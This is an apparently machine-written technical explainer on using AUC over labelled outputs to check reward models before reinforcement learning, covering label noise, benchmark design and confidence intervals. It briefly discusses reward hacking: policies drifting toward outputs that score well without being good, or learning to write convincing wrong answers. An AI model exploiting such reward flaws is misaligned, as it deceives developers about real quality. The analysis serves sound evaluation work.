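# Using AUC on preference pairs to validate reward models before reinforcement learning

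## Reward models, preference pairs and the area under the curve

A reward model gives an output a numerical score. Developers of language models use reward models to train other models. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model scores wrong answers highly, the policy drifts towards wrong answers, and the developer may discover this only after paying for the whole run. To catch the problem earlier, many developers first run the reward model on stored outputs already labelled correct or incorrect. They often summarise the result as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct output scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one. An AUC of 1 means that every correct output outscored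 every incorrect one, and random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual order of training a language model: pre-training on a large body of text, fine-tuning on demonstrations that people wrote, then reinforcement learning against a reward model. The last stage relies on comparisons because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer themselves. Each comparison gives a preference pair, which is two outputs with one labelled better and the other worse. In one pair from their survey, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the reader should check for recent changes, and the annotator preferred the second answer.

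To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being preferred, while a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 73%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)) over the pairs. The reward model is typically a pretrained language model with its final output layer replaced by one that returns a single number.

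That formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a given prompt does not change the loss, so training on pairs never sets a zero point. This is in some tension with how developers use the trained model. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) says that developers train the reward model as a classifier between a chosen and a rejected text, then have it return one scalar per text during reinforcement learning.

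Lambert points out in the book chapter *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often just the better of those shown, and that both may be wrong. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can label a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. Most of the evidence on AUC comes from tasks of this sort, because AUC needs a yes-or-no label for each output. Any errors in those labels carry over into the AUC.

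A reward model can be trained without preference pairs. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to read a coding agent's whole attempt at a software problem and answer YES or NO to whether it succeeded. The reward is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used no separate reward model. It replaced the policy's final answer with the reference answer and used the average probability that the policy assigned to the reference answer's tokens as the reward. A developer can compute an AUC for any of these rewards, because the calculation requires only scores and labels.

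### What the scores do in training

Suppose the policy has written five answers to one maths problem. Three are correct, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two are incorrect, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3.

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use these scores, and it involves no training. The developer samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Here that is the answer at 0.9, which is correct, and the order of the other four doesn't matter. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes a reward model trained on 33,242 human-rated pairs and used both for this kind of selection and as the reward in reinforcement learning.

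Policy-gradient training changes the policy itself. The update, in the form that Yu and colleagues give, is the average over sampled outputs of

reward × ∇ log π(output | prompt)

where π(output | prompt) is the probability that the policy assigns to the output, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make that output more likely. With the raw scores above, all five answers would get a push upwards, the good ones merely a larger push. So developers subtract a baseline first. Outputs above the baseline then become more likely and outputs below it less likely.

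A group baseline is the average reward of several outputs to the same prompt. For the five answers it is 0.58.

| Answer | Label | Score | Score minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.9 | +0.32 |
| B | incorrect | 0.7 | +0.12 |
| C | correct | 0.6 | +0.02 |
| D | correct | 0.4 | −0.18 |
| E | incorrect | 0.3 | −0.28 |

The update makes B more likely although it is wrong, and D less likely although it is right. Neither mistake would have affected best-of-n. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, about 0.21 here. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer with the average of the other four, which gives the same differences multiplied by 1.25. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage (the reward relative to the group) is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal,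 as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes for GRPO.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method in earlier work, is also a policy-gradient method, but it uses a separately learned value function as its baseline and limits how far each update can move the policy. Developers commonly add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the starting model, because a policy that drifts far can find outputs that score well without being good.

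Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs and skips the reinforcement-learning loop. Liu and colleagues set out the derivation. If a policy maximises reward minus τ times the KL penalty, its probability for each output is proportional to the reference model's probability times e^(r/τ). Solving for r gives τ log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every output to that prompt. The extra term cancels when one subtracts the score of one output from that of another. Putting the remainder into the Bradley–Terry formula, with β for τ, leaves a loss that contains the policy and no explicit reward:

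−log σ( β [ log π(better)/π_ref(better) − log π(worse)/π_ref(worse) ] )

A reward model can still be used to choose the pairs. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 answers per prompt, took the highest-scoring one as the better output and drew the worse one at a random rank. With the five answers above, this procedure would always choose A as the better output, but the worse one could well be C or D, which are both correct.

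### From a threshold to an area

Radar engineers developed the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve in the Second World War, when they had to decide how strong a signal should be before an operator treated it as an aircraft. A lower threshold detects more aircraft but raises more false alarms. A threshold can be applied to a reward model by accepting every output that scores at or above it. The true-positive rate is then the share of correct outputs that are accepted, and the false-positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that are accepted. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate (vertical) against the false-positive rate (horizontal) as the threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest.

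The curve for the five answers starts at (0, 0). At a threshold of 0.9, A passes and the true-positive rate rises to 1/3. At 0.7, B passes and the curve moves right to a false-positive rate of 1/2. C and D then raise the true-positive rate to 2/3 and to 1, and E moves the curve right to (1, 1). The area under the curve is made up of a strip of width 1/2 and height 1/3 and a strip of width 1/2 and height 1, so it equals 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3, or about 0.67.

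Counting pairs gives the same figure. There are three correct and two incorrect answers, hence six correct–incorrect pairs. A beats both B and E, while C and D each beat E and lose to B. That makes 4 wins in 6. The agreement is general: each rightward step of the curve belongs to one incorrect output, and the height of the curve at that step is the share of correct outputs that scored above it. Averaging those heights over all the incorrect outputs gives the area, and it also gives the share of pairs that the correct output wins. Writing s⁺ for the score of a random correct output and s⁻ for that of a random incorrect one,

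AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

The second term covers ties. Two tied outputs pass the threshold together, the curve moves diagonally, and the pair adds half a win.

Ties matter a lot for checkers that can only return pass or fail. Their ROC curve has a single corner, and the area under it reduces to ½(1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy verifiers, reports that the probability reward in *RLPR* reaches an AUC of about 0.90 against human labels on general-domain data, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based verifier and 0.69 for a verifier model. If the rule-based verifier gives only pass or fail, an AUC of 0.61 means that it passes correct answers only 22 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. Part of the gap between 0.61 and 0.90 may arise because a continuous score can separate answers that a pass-or-fail check would score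 the same.

### AUC and ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model gives the better output the higher score. It equals the AUC when the test set pairs every correct output with every incorrect one and ties count as half. Test sets usually include far fewer pairs. Some benchmarks use small sets of outputs instead of pairs and count a success only when the best output scores highest. Random guessing then succeeds 25% of the time with four outputs, compared with 50% for a pair.

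Frick and colleagues computed AUC and ranking accuracy on the same data. They sampled 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models, on benchmarks where a program can check correctness. For the AUC, they rescaled each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1 and used all the answers. For ranking accuracy, they drew five correct–incorrect pairs per prompt, partly because a language model acting as judge cannot easily compare 32 answers at once. A prompt with 12 correct and 20 incorrect answers has 240 possible pairs, so five is a small sample for any single prompt, but the sampling noise mostly averages out over several hundred prompts.

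The choice of pairs is the more serious difference. RewardBench, the earlier benchmark they compare theirs to, has 2,985 prompts and 5,970 responses, or one pair per prompt. A reward model's accuracy on it depends on how hard its makers made each pair. The AUC also depends on selection, but of individual outputs rather than pairs, so a pool full of absurd wrong answers will raise it.

*Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) reports an early use of AUC in this setting. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions, with a second objective that pulls together the model's internal representations of earlier and later parts of a good solution. Compared with ordinary pair training, this raised the AUC by roughly 0.05 on GSM8k and 0.09 on MATH, the two benchmarks closest to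 the training data, and by 0.04 on average over five others. A policy trained with PPO against the new reward model was 1.7 percentage points more accurate, on a weighted average, than one trained against the old. The higher AUC therefore went with a better policy, though this is one comparison between two reward models. The AUC was also calculated from a single answer per problem, so every pair compares answers to two different problems, whereas a group baseline compares only answers to the same problem.

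### Why developers test before training, and what they do with the result

The obvious way to judge a reward model is to train a policy with it and see how good the policy is. Frick and colleagues call this the gold standard but describe it as prohibitively expensive. Cost limited their own experiment to nine reward models, and judging the resulting policies took 12,190 human votes collected over six days. An offline test needs one pass of the reward model over stored outputs, and the same file can be reused for the next candidate.

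Some developers reject a reward model outright if its AUC falls below a fixed threshold, but an AUC can only be interpreted relative to the outputs it was measured on. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.72, 0.83, 0.78 and 0.88 for one kind of reward on four tasks. In *SWE-RM*, one training recipe gave an AUC of 0.805 on attempts by one coding model and 0.755 on attempts by a stronger one. A threshold of 0.8 would have passed or failed that recipe depending on which model's attempts the developer tested. A result near 0.5 on outputs like those the policy will write is easier to act on, because such a reward model barely separates right outputs from wrong ones.

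Ranking candidate reward models doesn't require a minimum AUC, but the differences in AUC must carry over to training. Those differences can be small. Shum and colleagues compared five mixes of successful and failed attempts in the reward model's training data, and the AUCs on the first coding model's attempts all fell between 0.778 and 0.805. They had 16,000 attempts for measuring AUC. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs, an AUC around 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than the whole spread between those mixes. Testing all the candidates on the same outputs removes some of that noise.

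A developer can also use the score to choose a checkpoint by deciding when to stop training the reward model. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) tracked accuracy on held-out pairs and stopped training roughly when it levelled off. This is less demanding than ranking in one respect, since the candidates are successive versions of one model and probably share many of the same faults. The developer needs the held-out score to level off at about the point where further training stops helping the policy, but a high score at that point is not evidence that the model is fit to use.

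Studies that test whether offline scores can rank reward models often train one policy per reward model and report a correlation coefficient. This number, between −1 and 1, describes how closely the downstream gains follow the offline scores, either along a straight line (Pearson) or in rank order (Spearman). It applies to the reward models in the study and can change a lot when there are few of them. It does not show how much gain to expect from a better score, or what score makes a reward model safe to use. *ARCHER* (2026) instead uses the Pearson formula to correlate a reward's scores with the correctness of individual outputs. Like the AUC, that correlation describes the reward on a fixed set of outputs and does not measure how a policy trained on it performs.

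## Where the labels come from and how their errors change the score

AUC is calculated as if the labels were correct. Developers get these labels from website visitors' votes, hand checks, answer-matching programs, unit tests and other language models. They often call the labels "verified" or "ground truth" regardless of the method.

### What "verified" means for each kind of label

The cheapest human labels come from people who are already using a chatbot. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. Frick and colleagues used 16,038 of these votes, cast by 6,120 people, for one half of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Nobody checks whether the winning answer is correct, and a visitor may have chosen it for its layout or length. Each vote also compares two answers without labeling either one individually, so the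 votes can be used to calculate ranking accuracy but not AUC directly.

People often disagree about which answer is better, so *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for older preference test sets at 60 to 70%. On the PPE votes, the best reward model reached 66.6%, and the best combination of language models acting as judges reached 68.6%. A reward model that scores 67% on votes may therefore be close to the best achievable result, whereas 67% on checked maths answers would leave a lot of room for improvement.

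Hand-checked pairs are more reliable but much slower to make. In RewardBench, people verified both answers in every pair, and the pairs were chosen so that one answer was worse for a clear reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Its reasoning section has 984 pairs of correct and buggy code in six programming languages, and 447 maths pairs that set a reference answer against a wrong answer from a language model. Because people wrote the reference answers, a reward model could rank many of the maths pairs correctly by recognising human writing, without checking the maths. *RM-Bench* (2024) removes this cue by having the same language model write both answers, which human annotators then check for correctness.

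"Verified" can mean different things within one benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) checked all 183 maths items by hand because automatic matching handled rounding, units and long answers poorly. For factual questions, GPT-4o labelled answers as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of four. The team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed and spot-checked the rest. For a third group, where a rewritten prompt had produced off-topic answers, they verified the method but not each item.

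When unit tests supply the labels, people review the problems instead of the outputs. SWE-bench is a set of software problems, each taken from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A proposed fix counts as correct if it passes both the tests that failed before the original repair and those that already passed. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems in 2024, and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Each new label then takes only computing time. The engineers thought the tests for those 500 problems were fair, but nobody reads the fixes that pass or fail them.

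Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used people for a small part of the labelling and models for the rest. They started with 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about 1 million pairs. Human annotators labelled a "gold" set. They could use search engines, code execution and language models, but had to make the final judgement themselves. Language models labelled a "silver" set, with similar gold pairs in their prompts as examples. In each round the team trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and looked for new pairs similar to those the model had got wrong.

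The second stage used no human labelling. If the best reward model from the first stage was confident enough about a pair, the pair went into the collection without relabelling. The team wanted labels for training reward models, and this method produces them with very little effort. It would be a poor way to build a test set, because pairs that a reward model confidently gets wrong are less likely to be kept unchanged.

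### How PPE selects its prompts

For the other half of PPE, Frick and colleagues wanted labels that an answer's style could not affect. They chose five benchmarks that come with a checker: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (following explicit instructions). For each of their four language models, they drew 500 prompts per benchmark, or all of them if there were fewer, and collected 32 answers to each prompt. They used several models because they expected a stronger model's answers to be harder to judge. They labelled each answer using a text match or unit tests.

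That procedure yields up to 320,000 labelled answers, but the benchmark excludes most of them. The team dropped every prompt on which a model got all 32 answers right or all 32 wrong, because those prompts offer no pair of right and wrong answers to compare. They also dropped prompts with fewer than 4 or more than 28 correct answers (under 10% or over 90%), with exceptions for benchmarks that had very few valid options. They then sampled 128 prompts per model and benchmark where enough were available, which left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers.

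The lower limit is partly meant to remove lucky guesses, where a model picks the right option after nonsensical reasoning, but it removes only some of them. A model that guesses blindly among ten options gets 3.2 of 32 answers right on average, and about 40% of the time it gets at least 4 right, which is enough to keep the prompt. With four options, about 97% of such prompts would stay. A reward model that gives these lucky answers low scores, as it should, is marked wrong on some pairs as a result.

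Because of the limits, the prompts in the test also depend on which model wrote the answers. A prompt can stay in the set for Llama-3-8B but drop out for GPT-4o-mini because GPT-4o-mini nearly always solves it. A developer who copies the procedure should sample answers from the policy they are about to train. The resulting AUC does not cover prompts that the policy almost never solves.

### Why planted mistakes are easier to spot

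Another reason Frick and colleagues sampled wrong answers from ordinary models is that deliberately produced errors may look different from those a reward model is given in training. Benchmark makers often produce such errors by altering a correct answer to make it wrong, or by changing the prompt so that the model has to make a mistake.

Pairs with deliberately inserted errors may also be easier. When a language model makes a mistake while trying to answer correctly, the mistake is usually one it rates as likely. A reward model is usually built from a similar language model, so it may well rate the same mistake as likely too. A model told to insert an error has to depart from what it would otherwise write, and the result can look odd. For example, one rejected answer in RewardBench 2, presumably produced by such an instruction, invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes in Test cricket.

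Malik and colleagues built three versions of their factual questions, in which the rejected answers were all natural, all generated from a prompt asking for subtle errors, or a mixture. Reward models did worst on the all-natural version, but natural errors alone gave too few items, so the published set mixes the two. The team also compared sets where one model wrote all four answers with sets where different models wrote them, and found no clear difference in difficulty.

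Planted errors also seem easier to detect than natural ones when scores are compared across benchmarks. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B picked the better answer in 97.3% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs. On PPE, where the errors are natural, it did so in 71% of pairs on MATH and 54% on MBPP-Plus, barely better than chance. The prompts and the models that wrote the answers also differ between the benchmarks, so planted errors may explain only part of the gap. Still, a developer who saw only the RewardBench score would have greatly overestimated this reward model's accuracy on code. Easy pairs also do little to rank candidate reward models, since nearly all of them get those pairs right.

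### What random label errors do to the AUC

Suppose a share α of the outputs labelled correct are actually incorrect, and a share β of those labelled incorrect are actually correct. Suppose also that the errors are unrelated to the reward model's scores, so wrongly labelled outputs have the same score distribution as other outputs of their true class. Let A be the true AUC. If we draw one output from each labelled set, each label may be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

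| From the "correct" set | From the "incorrect" set | Probability of this case | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| truly correct | truly incorrect | (1 − α)(1 − β) | A |
| truly correct | truly correct | (1 − α)β | ½ |
| truly incorrect | truly incorrect | α(1 − β) | ½ |
| truly incorrect | truly correct | αβ | 1 − A |

Ties count as half a win throughout. The observed AUC is the sum of the last two columns multiplied together. Measured from ½, the two middle rows contribute nothing, the first contributes (1 − α)(1 − β)(A − ½), and the last contributes −αβ(A − ½). Since (1 − α)(1 − β) − αβ = 1 − α − β,

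observed AUC − ½ = (1 − α − β)(A − ½)

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves the same formula differently, by writing the AUC as an average of error rates over many thresholds. With α = β = 0.1, a true AUC of 0.90 is measured as ½ + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.82, and a perfect reward model would score 0.90.

Noise of this kind pulls every expected AUC towards ½ by the same factor, so it does not change the expected order of the candidates. Menon and colleagues present evidence that very few other measures have this property. But the noise also shrinks the gaps between candidates. In the example above, a true difference of 0.02 becomes 0.016, which takes roughly one and a half times as much data to detect. The effect on a fixed AUC threshold is worse. With the same noise, a developer who requires a measured AUC of 0.85 would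 reject a reward model whose true AUC is 0.90.

Checkers usually come with a different pair of error rates: the share of truly correct outputs that they fail (ρ₊) and the share of truly incorrect outputs that they pass (ρ₋). Converting these into α and β requires the share π of outputs that are truly correct. In Menon and colleagues' notation, the share labelled correct is π′ = (1 − ρ₊)π + ρ₋(1 − π), and then

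α = (1 − π)ρ₋ / π′ and β = πρ₊ / (1 − π′)

How much label errors change the score depends heavily on the share of correct outputs. The next table assumes a checker that mislabels 5% of correct outputs and 5% of incorrect ones, and a reward model whose true AUC is 0.90.

| Truly correct outputs | α | β | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
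| 5% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

When only one output in twenty is correct, half of the outputs that pass this checker are wrong. The same reward model and checker therefore give a much lower AUC on hard problems than on moderate ones. PPE's 10% limit gives some protection against this, in addition to its effect on lucky guesses.

A developer who knows α and β can undo the shrinkage by dividing the observed AUC's distance from ½ by 1 − α − β. In practice, the developer has to estimate α and β by checking a random sample from each labelled set by hand. The estimates will be rough, since finding 10 errors in 100 outputs is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 18%. The division also magnifies the AUC's sampling error.

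### Errors that the labels and the reward model share

This assumes that label errors are unrelated to the scores, which is hard to believe in many real cases. A fluent, confident wrong answer is more likely than a clumsy one to fool both a labeller and a reward model. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies the broader problem in which the chance of a wrong label can depend on the item.

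The five maths answers used earlier show how much difference this makes. Their scores were 0.9 (correct), 0.7 (incorrect), 0.6 (correct), 0.4 (correct) and 0.3 (incorrect), and the AUC was 0.67. Suppose the labeller makes two mistakes, one in each direction. There are six ways to choose them, and the average AUC over all six is 0.53, which matches the formula. But if the labeller's mistakes match the reward model's, the labeller marks the incorrect answer at 0.7 as correct and the correct answer at 0.4 as incorrect. Every output labelled correct then scores higher than every output labelled incorrect, so the AUC rises to 1 and a mediocre reward model appears perfect.

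Shared errors are a particular worry when a language model supplies the labels. Malik and colleagues compared how different reward models ranked answers from eight models to 977 prompts. They found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model or its close relatives somewhat higher than other reward models did. Earlier work had found a similar self-preference in language models acting as judges. If the judge and the reward model come from the same family, both may favour that family's answers, and their agreement will raise the AUC even when both are wrong. Malik and colleagues didn't measure how much this adds to a score, but it led them to draw answers from a wide range of models. Their two judges of factual accuracy also came from different companies.

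Human labels have the same weakness when people judge by impression, and training can make it worse by teaching a policy to write wrong answers that people find convincing. SWE-bench Verified shows that tests that run the code can also give wrong labels, even after careful screening by people.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3, one of its reasoning models, had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked every reported fault. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in at least 59.4% of the 138. That percentage can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the audit picked problems that models often failed. The roughly 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the 500, but the audit did not cover 362 of those.

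Most of the faults cause correct fixes to fail. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require a detail that the description doesn't mention. The tests for one problem, from the code-checking tool Pylint, import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features beyond those described. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

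If such a fault makes every correct fix fail, all the outputs for that problem are labelled incorrect. A within-prompt AUC can't be calculated for the problem, because there is no output labelled correct to compare with the others. A pooled AUC still includes these outputs, so it falls when the reward model gives the good fixes high scores.

The audit also showed how the same faults could raise an AUC. Some models pass the faulty tests because the original repair was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a remembered parameter, `edit_only`, which the tests required but the description did not explicitly ask for. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair, or specific wording from the problem statement, for at least some tasks.

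A reward model built on a model like that may give higher scores to fixes that resemble the original repair. The faulty tests also pass those fixes and reject equally good ones that look different. This shared bias raises the reward model's AUC, although it may be no better at telling whether a bug is gone. The advantage would disappear on a new codebase, where the model has not memorised the repair. OpenAI tested no reward models in the audit, so the size of the effect is unknown.

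Collecting more labels from the same source doesn't correct the errors they share, but a second source with different weaknesses can expose them. For code, engineers might read a random sample of fixes that passed and fixes that failed. The original labels inflate the reward model's AUC if outputs wrongly labelled correct have unusually high scores for incorrect outputs, or if those wrongly labelled incorrect have unusually low scores for correct ones.

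### How precise the number is

Even with perfect labels, an AUC measured on a sample will differ from the AUC the developer would get with unlimited data. The simplest case is a set of independent pairs, each with its own prompt and its own two outputs. If the reward model scores the preferred output higher in 80% of 500 such pairs, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.035, on either side, from 0.765 to 0.835. Halving its width takes four times as many pairs.

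The standard error of an AUC over all correct–incorrect pairs needs a different calculation, because each output appears in many pairs. The earlier example of 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs has 10,000 pairs and a standard error of about 0.03. Treating those pairs as independent would give a standard error of only 0.004, which is too small because one incorrect output with an unusually high score can make the reward model rank up to 100 pairs wrongly.

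Pairs that share a prompt also make the score less certain, because their results tend to be correlated. When a model answers a maths question 32 times, many of the wrong answers may contain the same slip, and a reward model that misses it in one will probably miss it in the rest. This affects PPE's ranking accuracy, which uses five pairs per prompt. A standard approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the results of two pairs from the same prompt. For 500 pairs, five from each of 100 prompts, a ρ of 0.3 makes the variance 2.2 times as large and widens the interval around a score of 0.80 from ±0.035 to about ±0.052. If all five pairs from a prompt always gave the same result, the 500 pairs would be only as informative as 100 independent pairs, and the interval would be ±0.078.

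The developer can avoid guessing ρ by resampling whole prompts. From a test set with 100 prompts, the developer draws 100 at random with replacement, including all of a prompt's outputs each time it is drawn. They compute the AUC on this sample, repeat the process a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Because outputs to the same prompt are always drawn together, the spread of the results reflects how much they have in common. The method works for both pooled and within-prompt AUC, but it becomes unreliable with only a handful of prompts.

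In a set like PPE's, the same question can appear with answers from more than one model, so the developer should resample all the answers to a question together. To compare two reward models, the developer computes both AUCs on each resampled set and records the difference, which largely cancels out the noise that the two reward models share.

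## What the score leaves out: reward sizes, prompts and the highest-scored outputs

Even with perfect labels and unlimited data, AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Policy-gradient training also depends on how far apart the scores are, and with a group baseline it compares only outputs to the same prompt. Best-of-n uses only the highest score. A reward model can therefore have a high AUC and still push a policy towards wrong answers.

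### Reward sizes

Suppose a second reward model scores the five maths answers used earlier 0.95 (correct), 0.94 (incorrect), 0.30 (correct), 0.20 (correct) and 0.10 (incorrect). The order hasn't changed, so the AUC is still 0.67. But the average score falls from 0.63 to 0.48 for correct answers and rises from 0.50 to 0.52 for incorrect ones, so the second model gives incorrect answers a higher reward on average.

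These averages set the direction of training in the simplest possible policy. Suppose the policy answers a single prompt and has one adjustable number, a logit z, which gives a correct output the probability p = σ(z). Raising z makes correct outputs more likely: log p changes at the rate 1 − p, and log(1 − p) at the rate −p. The policy-gradient update multiplies each rate by the reward and averages over the outputs. Writing μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the mean rewards of correct and incorrect outputs,

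expected push on z = p · μ⁺ · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · μ⁻ · (−p) = p(1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for GRPO, with advantages in place of raw rewards. The factor p(1 − p) is never negative, so the expression's sign depends entirely on the mean gap, μ⁺ − μ⁻. Subtracting a fixed baseline shifts both means equally and does not change the gap.

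Now suppose a reward model gives every correct output 0.45. It gives 90% of incorrect outputs 0.40, but the other 10% contain something it overrates and score 1.0. A random correct output beats a random incorrect one 90% of the time, so the AUC is 0.90. The mean reward of incorrect outputs is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.46. The mean gap is therefore −0.01, so training in this simple model favours incorrect outputs.

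The mean gap can also be written in terms of pairs. If there are no ties,

mean gap = AUC × (average winning margin) − (1 − AUC) × (average losing margin)

where the margins are the score differences in the pairs that the correct output wins and loses. In the example this is 0.90 × 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.55 = −0.01. The correct outputs win nine times as often but lose by eleven times as much.

The gap can be negative at any AUC below 1. For example, if correct outputs score 0.401 and only 1% of incorrect outputs score 1.0, the AUC is 0.99 but the gap is −0.005. Conversely, swapping the labels in the original example gives an AUC of 0.10 and a gap of +0.01, so a developer who trusted the AUC would reject a reward model that pushes weakly in the right direction.

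A real policy can treat different kinds of wrong answer differently, which a single logit cannot represent. Suppose p is 0.5 and the policy has separate logits for correct outputs, ordinary wrong ones and overrated wrong ones. The average reward is 0.455, and only the overrated outputs score above it, so only their logit rises. Correct outputs may still make up a larger share at first, because the logit for ordinary wrong outputs falls more. But as overrated outputs become common, the average reward rises and correct outputs fall further below it. A developer who checked accuracy only early in the run could miss the problem.

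GRPO complicates this further because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. With p = 0.5 and groups of eight, about 66% of groups contain no output scored 1.0. The only scores in those groups are 0.45 and 0.40, and the division turns that small difference into a large one. In groups with a 1.0, the standard deviation is much larger, which shrinks the advantages. The average push on the single logit across all groups is about +0.26, in favour of correct outputs. In very large groups it is about −0.02. Small groups therefore give some protection against rare, extreme errors. However, the overrated outputs still get a large positive advantage whenever they appear, and a policy that can distinguish them from other outputs may learn to produce more of them.

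For pass-or-fail rewards, the AUC determines the gap between the mean rewards of correct and incorrect outputs. These means are the true-positive and false-positive rates, and the difference between them equals 2 × AUC − 1, so any AUC above 0.5 pushes training in the right direction. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with GRPO. Validation accuracy rose when the true-positive rate was higher than the false-positive rate and fell when it was lower. In their mathematical model, errors slow learning without changing where it ends, as long as the true-positive rate stays above the false-positive rate as the policy changes.

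Developers can get a similar guarantee from a continuous score by replacing it with a rank. If an output's reward is the share of the policy's outputs to the same prompt that it outscores, counting ties as half, then the mean gap equals the AUC for that prompt minus ½. In the example with the overrated outputs, the gap would change from −0.01 to +0.40. However, ranks discard real information about the size of differences, so a barely better answer and a far better one can receive the same reward.

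### The highest-scored outputs

Best-of-n depends on the reward model's errors among the highest-scored outputs. In the same example with p = 0.5, each sampled output has a 5% chance of being incorrect and scoring 1.0, and best-of-n selects such an output if the sample contains even one. The chance of at least one among 32 samples is 1 − 0.95³² = 0.81, so best-of-32 picks an incorrect output about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for picking one of the 32 at random.

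The table compares this reward model with another that also has an AUC of 0.90. The second model gives 0.40 to every incorrect output, 0.45 to 90% of correct outputs, and 0.30 to the remaining 10%.

| | Overrates 10% of incorrect outputs | Underrates 10% of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean gap | −0.01 | +0.035 |
| Correct pick, n = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Correct pick, n = 4 | 77% | 91% |
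| Correct pick, n = 16 | 44% | over 99.9% |
| Correct pick, n = 32 | 19% | over 99.9% |

A reward model that underrates a tenth of the good answers does little harm to best-of-n selection, since the samples usually include other good ones. But if it overrates a tenth of the bad answers, selection improves at first as n grows and then fails, because a larger sample is more likely to contain one of those bad answers.

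The two ROC curves have the same area under them but quite different shapes. The overrating model's curve stays at zero until the false-positive rate reaches 0.1, while the underrating model's curve reaches a true-positive rate of 0.9 before there are any false positives. According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), the loss from sampling with an imperfect verifier generally depends on the verifier's ROC curve and on how well the generator covers good answers. The area under the curve is too coarse a summary to predict that loss.

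The same problem affects pass-or-fail verifiers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that draws n outputs and submits a random one from those the verifier accepts. As n grows, its success rate approaches

TPR · p / (TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p))

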